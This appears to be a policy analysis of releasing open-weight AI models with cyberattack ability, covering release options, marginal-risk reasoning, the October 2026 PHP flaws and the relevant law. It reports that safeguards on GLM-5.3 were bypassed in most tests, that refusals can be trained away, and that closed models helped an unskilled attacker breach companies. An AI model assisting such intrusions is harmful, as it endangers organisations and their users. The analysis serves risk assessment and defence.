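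These accounts do not show how often such blocks occur, and some have been used in political arguments. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks cited one developer's figure of 15 serious bugs that Kimi K3 had fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused.

Verified access has also produced large benefits. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that members of Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic programme for organisations that secure critical software, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Nobody knows how many they would have found with other tools.

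### What an open-weight developer could copy

An open-weight developer could publish a general model and keep its strongest security version on its own service. There it could filter requests, check users' identities, set levels of access, close abusive accounts and withdraw that version if something went wrong. Moonshot already runs a service for its models, so it would have some of the infrastructure. But it would still need staff to review applications, improve filters and respond to abuse at any hour, which a small developer may not be able to afford.

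The published and hosted versions would need different weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ largely in their safeguards. This works because Anthropic does not publish the weights of either. An open-weight developer that released the equivalent of Fable would also be releasing the equivalent of Mythos, since downloaders could run it without the filters and train away the refusals.

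The published version would therefore have to lack the dangerous skill, through data filtering or a removable module, and be much weaker at attacks than the version kept on a server. Moonshot's filtered and unfiltered versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro were so close in attack skill that keeping the unfiltered one on a server would have denied attackers very little.

A larger gap would protect more people but take more away from defenders who need a private model. Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2 partly because it kept stolen credentials on their own machines. A stronger model on the developer's service would not have kept them there, even if the developer had approved access immediately. For such teams, the developer could supply the stronger weights under contract to a few vetted organisations, but someone could steal or leak any of the extra copies.

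## Deciding whether to publish the weights

There are several options between full publication and none, such as supplying the weights of stronger models to a few vetted organisations. A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time but can't withdraw them afterwards, so publishing needs stronger evidence than waiting.

### Five ways to release a model

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone removes the model's refusals or trains it for attacks, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release or access for vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

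The table applies these zones to five options. The framework doesn't treat filtered or smaller models as separate options, but its tests work as well for them as for any other model.

| Option | When it makes sense | Evidence it should rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | The model is in the green zone | A worst-case test of modified versions, and a comparison with models that people can already get |
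| Publish a filtered version | The full model is too dangerous, but the filtered one is in the green zone | The same tests on the filtered model, including how quickly it relearns the missing skill |
| Delay | The model is in the yellow or red zone, and something will change during the delay | A list of the repairs or test results that the developer is waiting for |
| Publish a smaller model | The large model fails the tests and the small one passes | A separate worst-case test of the small model |
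| Offer only a hosted service | Filters and monitoring lower the risk enough | Tests of the service with its safeguards on, and good protection against theft of the weights |

Some research supports publishing a smaller model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous ability more when the model is larger. But Cisco's tiny Antares models do well at one narrow security task, so a developer can't assume that a small model is harmless.

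The framework also calls for new tests after any material change to the training data, the later stages of training, the model's tools or how people can access it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was a retrained version of K3, so K3's July results weren't enough to decide whether to publish K3.1 Pro's weights. Moving from a hosted service to published weights also counts as such a change, even if the weights are identical.

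Delaying a release helps little unless the developer uses the time. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access at first, in controlled environments, and that the company had specifically trained the model to find flaws. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, present this release as an example of good practice.

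The staged release gave defenders access to the model a few weeks before everyone else, but it didn't fix the model's weak refusals. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. A staged release only delays publication briefly if the developer already expects to publish whatever the partners find.

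Tse and colleagues decide where the zones begin by weighing the danger against society's ability to absorb it. The danger depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. The same model could therefore be too dangerous in spring and acceptable in autumn, if defenders have repaired enough software in between. This approach makes sense for cyberattacks because repairs change the risk. But the framework gives no scores or success rates for the zones and relies on a "holistic judgment". Two careful developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a developer in a hurry could probably justify choosing green.

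### Marginal risk and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Marginal risk can be written as a difference:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible harms. Both size and probability are hard to estimate, and the probability is easy to get wrong because the estimate has to account for the models that attackers already have and those that other developers are about to publish.

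Suppose a release would add $10 million a month to the damage from cyberattacks, and a rival will publish an equally capable model in three months regardless. The marginal risk of the release is then about $30 million. If the rival's model were two years away, it would be about $240 million. The marginal risk is negative if defenders use the model to prevent more damage than attackers cause with it.

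Moonshot had a fairly good argument of this kind when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. On Moonshot's own test of exploit writing, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had scored slightly higher than Kimi. An attacker who could already run DeepSeek's model would seem to gain little from Kimi.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The two models may differ by only one task out of 21, and an outside index put K3.1 Pro ahead. Attackers can also use both models, so one that is weaker on average can still give them something new. DeepSeek's model would have failed three of the 21 tasks, and if K3.1 Pro solves one of those, someone with both models can solve 19 tasks instead of 18.

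Moonshot's test also covered only one part of an attack. AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro on defended networks on 8 December, about five weeks after the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. Moonshot would have made a fuller case for releasing K3.1 Pro by comparing it with DeepSeek's model on whole attacks, after modifying both models for harmful use.

The harm that would occur without a release also depends on what closed models let people do. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case, investigated by the research group OALABS, in which one person used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The attacker had little skill and gave only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of the usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

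That case lowers the marginal risk of an open-weight model with similar abilities, because the attacker didn't need one. But closed providers have since made their filters much stricter. If those filters shut out attackers like this one, a new open-weight model adds more harm than it would have in early 2026. A developer has to estimate what attackers can already get on the day of release, because closed models may have become less useful to attackers since the last comparison.

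### When every developer points to the last release

Comparing a model with its nearest rival makes almost any release look harmless. K3.1 Pro scored slightly below V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's test, but far above Kimi K3, which was only three months old. DeepSeek can cite K3.1 Pro to justify releasing its next model, and Moonshot can then cite that model to justify another release of its own.

If each new model raises expected harm by 5% over the previous level, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. But after ten releases, expected harm is 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), without anyone having decided to accept that total increase.

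Özcan and colleagues call this kind of baseline "a moving target" in their criticism of the gpt-oss decision. They write that within weeks of that release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's comparison may have been correct for its own model, but the public couldn't learn from it how much the whole series of releases would raise the baseline.

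Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases add up, and recommend that developers regularly check whether the trend has changed what is safe to release. But part of their framework bases testing on how an open-weight model compares with the best closed models. It asks for the most intensive testing and an outside audit when the open-weight model is better, standard tests when it is about level, and lighter tests when it is well behind. A model that is well behind in 2027 could be far more dangerous than one that led in 2025, yet it would get lighter tests.

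A developer can reduce this problem by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as everything publicly available on 1 January 2026, and by setting a limit that doesn't change when a rival releases something. For example, it could decide not to publish a model that regularly completes attacks on a network with up-to-date software until most organisations with such networks have better defences.

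A developer that adopts a fixed limit alone loses users to a less careful rival, and attackers download the rival's model instead. This is the best argument for relying on marginal risk, and it is sound for one company deciding on one release. But relying on marginal risk fails as a policy for the industry, because each company treats the others' conduct as given. Özcan and colleagues therefore want shared standards, under which stricter conditions would apply to more capable models and some weights might go only to verified users.

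### Who gains from wide release

Saxe makes a case for wide release that doesn't depend on marginal risk, arguing that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and have the chance to repair software first. Saxe also argues that defenders have more to gain from AI because they know they are losing, while a skilled, well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation by ordinary means.

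Saxe also thinks that restriction won't work, because it would require the United States and China to cooperate more than they have on other matters. If American companies stop publishing strong models, Saxe argues, organisations in democratic countries will run Chinese ones, which will issue commands on their servers. Saxe considers this a greater danger than helping attackers. The argument concerns who should publish and doesn't show that a particular model is safe. It also gives Moonshot or Z.AI no reason to publish.

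Much of what Saxe wants defenders to do is routine work to fix weaknesses such as missing second login factors, old software with known flaws, administration pages that anyone on the internet can reach, and accounts with more permissions than they need. Attackers get into most networks through weaknesses like these. A model can find them quickly, but somebody still has to close the page or replace the software.

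The same facts also support caution. AISI stresses that a release is irreversible and that repairs take time. A repair protects a system only once it is installed, so attackers can keep using a flaw on every system still waiting for the repair. Defenders may well benefit in the long run but suffer a damaging year first. If so, releasing a model later would give them most of the benefit with less of the damage.

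Saxe also makes one of the better arguments against wide release. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe points out that attackers who used the best closed models had to work where the provider could watch them, and risked exposure later. GLM-5.2 was good enough at long tasks that attackers no longer had to accept that risk to get a capable model. This is consistent with Saxe's other position, because if capable open-weight models have already removed the attackers' main handicap, restrictions on closed models mostly hold back defenders. But the argument still counts against publishing the next open-weight model, which would give attackers the same freedom and more ability.

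Uren takes a third view, expecting everyone to eventually have a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer and wanting governments to spend their effort on securing systems. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren's advice is good for governments but settles less for a developer, because even if a skill is certain to spread, delaying it from this month to next year gives people time to make repairs.

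These positions differ mostly over how quickly defenders would use a new open-weight model to find and repair flaws. If they would do both within weeks, Saxe is probably right. But if finding flaws takes days and repairing them takes months, attackers have the advantage in the first months after a release. The events of October 2026 gave some evidence on this.

### Black October

The most serious disclosure of that month concerned PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Two related flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) cites an estimate that they affected more than 70% of the internet, though some people considered the danger exaggerated. *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that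 GitLab's flaw affected 12 years of versions that customers run themselves.

Defenders used closed models to find the PHP flaws, then reported them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* confirms that the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol as part of an OpenAI programme, and Silcock reports that another security company, Wiz, used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says AI found the flaws before attackers did.

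News of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready, and Silcock writes that attacks had begun by the time PHP released it. No public report names the tools those attackers used. Nobody has shown that an open-weight model was used to find or exploit any of the major October flaws. An attacker could have used one without leaving evidence, but Black October is not proof that open weights caused a wave of attacks.

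The month's events show that AI can now find serious flaws faster than people repair them, and open-weight models are only months behind the closed models that found them. Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying PHP problem on the same day. When two teams find a flaw at the same time, a third team may soon find it too and may not report it.

The wave of disclosures also tested Nathan Lambert's claim that the world would have coped with open weights for Claude Mythos. In early October, he argued that a leak would have increased the number of attacks without changing their nature, and that predictions of crippled infrastructure would soon be put to a real test. Lambert had taken the Mythos case more seriously than earlier alarms from the start. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which set out his earlier position, called the case "more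 nuanced" than previous arguments against open weights.

On 30 October, Lambert mostly stood by this claim, but distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public services no longer working. Lambert admitted that the line between these two futures is thin. The chaos had so far mostly affected organisations that run large digital products, though that could change. Lambert also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

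Lambert treats a report that emergency security teams were strained as a sign that the system was working, since people were repairing things. But the strain is also a reason for caution about the next release, because teams already working at their limit will take longer to deal with whatever a new model finds. The events of October therefore weaken Lambert's original claim somewhat, but they don't directly measure the harm from open weights, because the known discoveries all came from closed models and from defenders.

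### Using the lag to prepare

Open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity ability by roughly four to seven months, so defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before a comparable open-weight model appears. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first for this purpose, and they had found more than 10,000 flaws by their first progress report.

The PHP case shows how quickly those months can pass. The table lists its dates beside those of the models. The PHP dates come mainly from The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

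| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and its programme for defenders |
| 30 July | Calif begins to check PHP |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the main flaw |
| 14 August | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3 and gives selected partners access |
| By 29 September | The weights of GLM-5.3 are public |
| 21 October | PHP releases the repair |
| 19 November | PHP has repaired seven more critical problems, one of which the October repair had left behind |

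PHP's team took 71 days from the first report to release the repair, although it gave the work top priority and eventually worked through weekends. That is more than half of a four-month lag and about a third of a seven-month one. By then GLM-5.3, an open-weight model similar to Mythos Preview, had been public for at least three weeks, so PHP's head start ended before the repair was out. There is no sign that anyone used GLM-5.3 to find this flaw.

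Early access to a model would not have been enough on its own. The PHP Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year. Its developers had seen the first signs of the underlying problem in 2024, but nobody could show then that it was dangerous. The Foundation calls the delay in fixing it a "structural failure". Each possible repair broke something else, the security team worked by consensus, and the few people who understood that part of the code had other duties.

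Checking reports took time too. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be mistaken, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps to sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every repair. A developer that gives maintainers a powerful model and nothing else may just give them more reports to check. It should send them confirmed reports with a suggested repair, and preferably pay for someone to help.

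*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes the November repairs. Website owners who had hurried to install the October version had to update again a month later, which is another reason to allow more time than the first repair seems to need.

Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw. The time between publishing a fix and getting it to users is called the patch gap, and GLM-5.3 used this gap in tests that Ament and colleagues ran on Firefox, which has about 200 million users. Silcock suggests assuming that a working exploit is circulating as soon as a project announces a fix. Projects could once publish changes quietly and include them in the next scheduled version, but they now have a strong reason to publish and deliver a fix on the same day.

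Operators need advance warning of a flaw so that staff are ready to install the repair, but each additional person who knows about the flaw could leak it. While PHP's developers were still working on the repair, OpenAI and its partners prepared protections with companies such as Cloudflare, which can block some attacks before they reach a website. Two days before the planned release, details began to spread online, and PHP brought the repair forward by a day. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage plan for such cases, in which the maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first.

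An open-weight developer could prepare in much the same way before it publishes. It could use its model, including a version without refusals, to search widely used open-source software for flaws, report what it finds and give the maintainers free access to the hosted version. The publication date should then depend on how many of the serious flaws have fixes that users have had time to install. Giving selected partners a few weeks of access, as with GLM-5.3, allows enough time to find many flaws but not enough to fix a flaw like PHP's.

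The developer can't wait until every machine is patched, since some never will be. A rival may also publish a similar model first, after which further delay would protect hardly anyone. A reasonable plan would set a minimum delay, perhaps three months, and let the developer end it early if a comparable open-weight model appears. The developer should announce this exception in advance, because one first announced on the day of a rival's launch would be hard to believe.

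### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law leaves most of this decision to the developer. The clearest binding rules for open-weight models are in the European Union's AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU wherever the developer is based.

Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and have to publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify as free and open-source if it makes some commercial users sign a separate agreement. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify because it has special terms for large hosts.

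The relief does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the largest coding models may well exceed. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them (including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

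These duties come from the EU's AI Act, although Tse and colleagues describe them as requirements of the Code of Practice. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the duties. It is still useful in this field because it lists cyberattacks among the risks to assess. Neither text sets a level of cyberattack capability above which publishing a model's weights is illegal.

Someone who changes a published model can become responsible for it under the Act if the changes significantly affect its abilities or risks. The Commission's guidelines suggest checking whether the new training used more than a third as much computing power as the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule will rarely apply to people who publish models altered in this way.

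In the United States, the executive order of 2 June 2026 binds federal agencies. An executive order can't by itself forbid a private company from publishing a model, because agencies need authority from Congress to do that. Export law provides one such authority, and the Commerce Department used it that same month to require a licence for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A US developer therefore has to follow agency actions as well as the order.

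China published draft export controls in October 2026 that set thresholds for which model weights they would cover. They have no legal force until the government adopts them, but they could matter more than any other text discussed here, because the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and weights published online are immediately available abroad. A separate Chinese rule, in force since August 2023, requires companies to register generative AI services that can influence public opinion, and to assess their security, before offering them to the public in China. Because this rule covers services, it does little to control what people do with weights they run themselves.

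China's national committee for cybersecurity standards has also issued an AI safety framework. The committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and state which uses they prohibit. Its framework is guidance, like the one by Tse and colleagues.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Effect on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Testing and reporting duties for the most capable models, with some relief for open-source ones |
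| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | One way to show that a developer follows the Act |
| US executive order of 2 June | Binding on federal agencies | Reaches developers only through what the agencies do with their existing powers |
| China's export controls of October | Draft | Would cover weights above set thresholds |
| China's registration rule | Binding | Applies to public services in China |
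| China's AI safety framework | Voluntary | Recommends shared rules and warnings to users |
| Framework by Tse and colleagues | Voluntary | Recommends tests and release options |

A developer can comply with every binding text in this table and still publish a model that helps people break into hospitals. The EU's duties come closest to preventing this, because they require the developer to look for serious risks before release and reduce them. The Act also requires incident reports, but these will be of limited use when the developer can't see what people do with the model.
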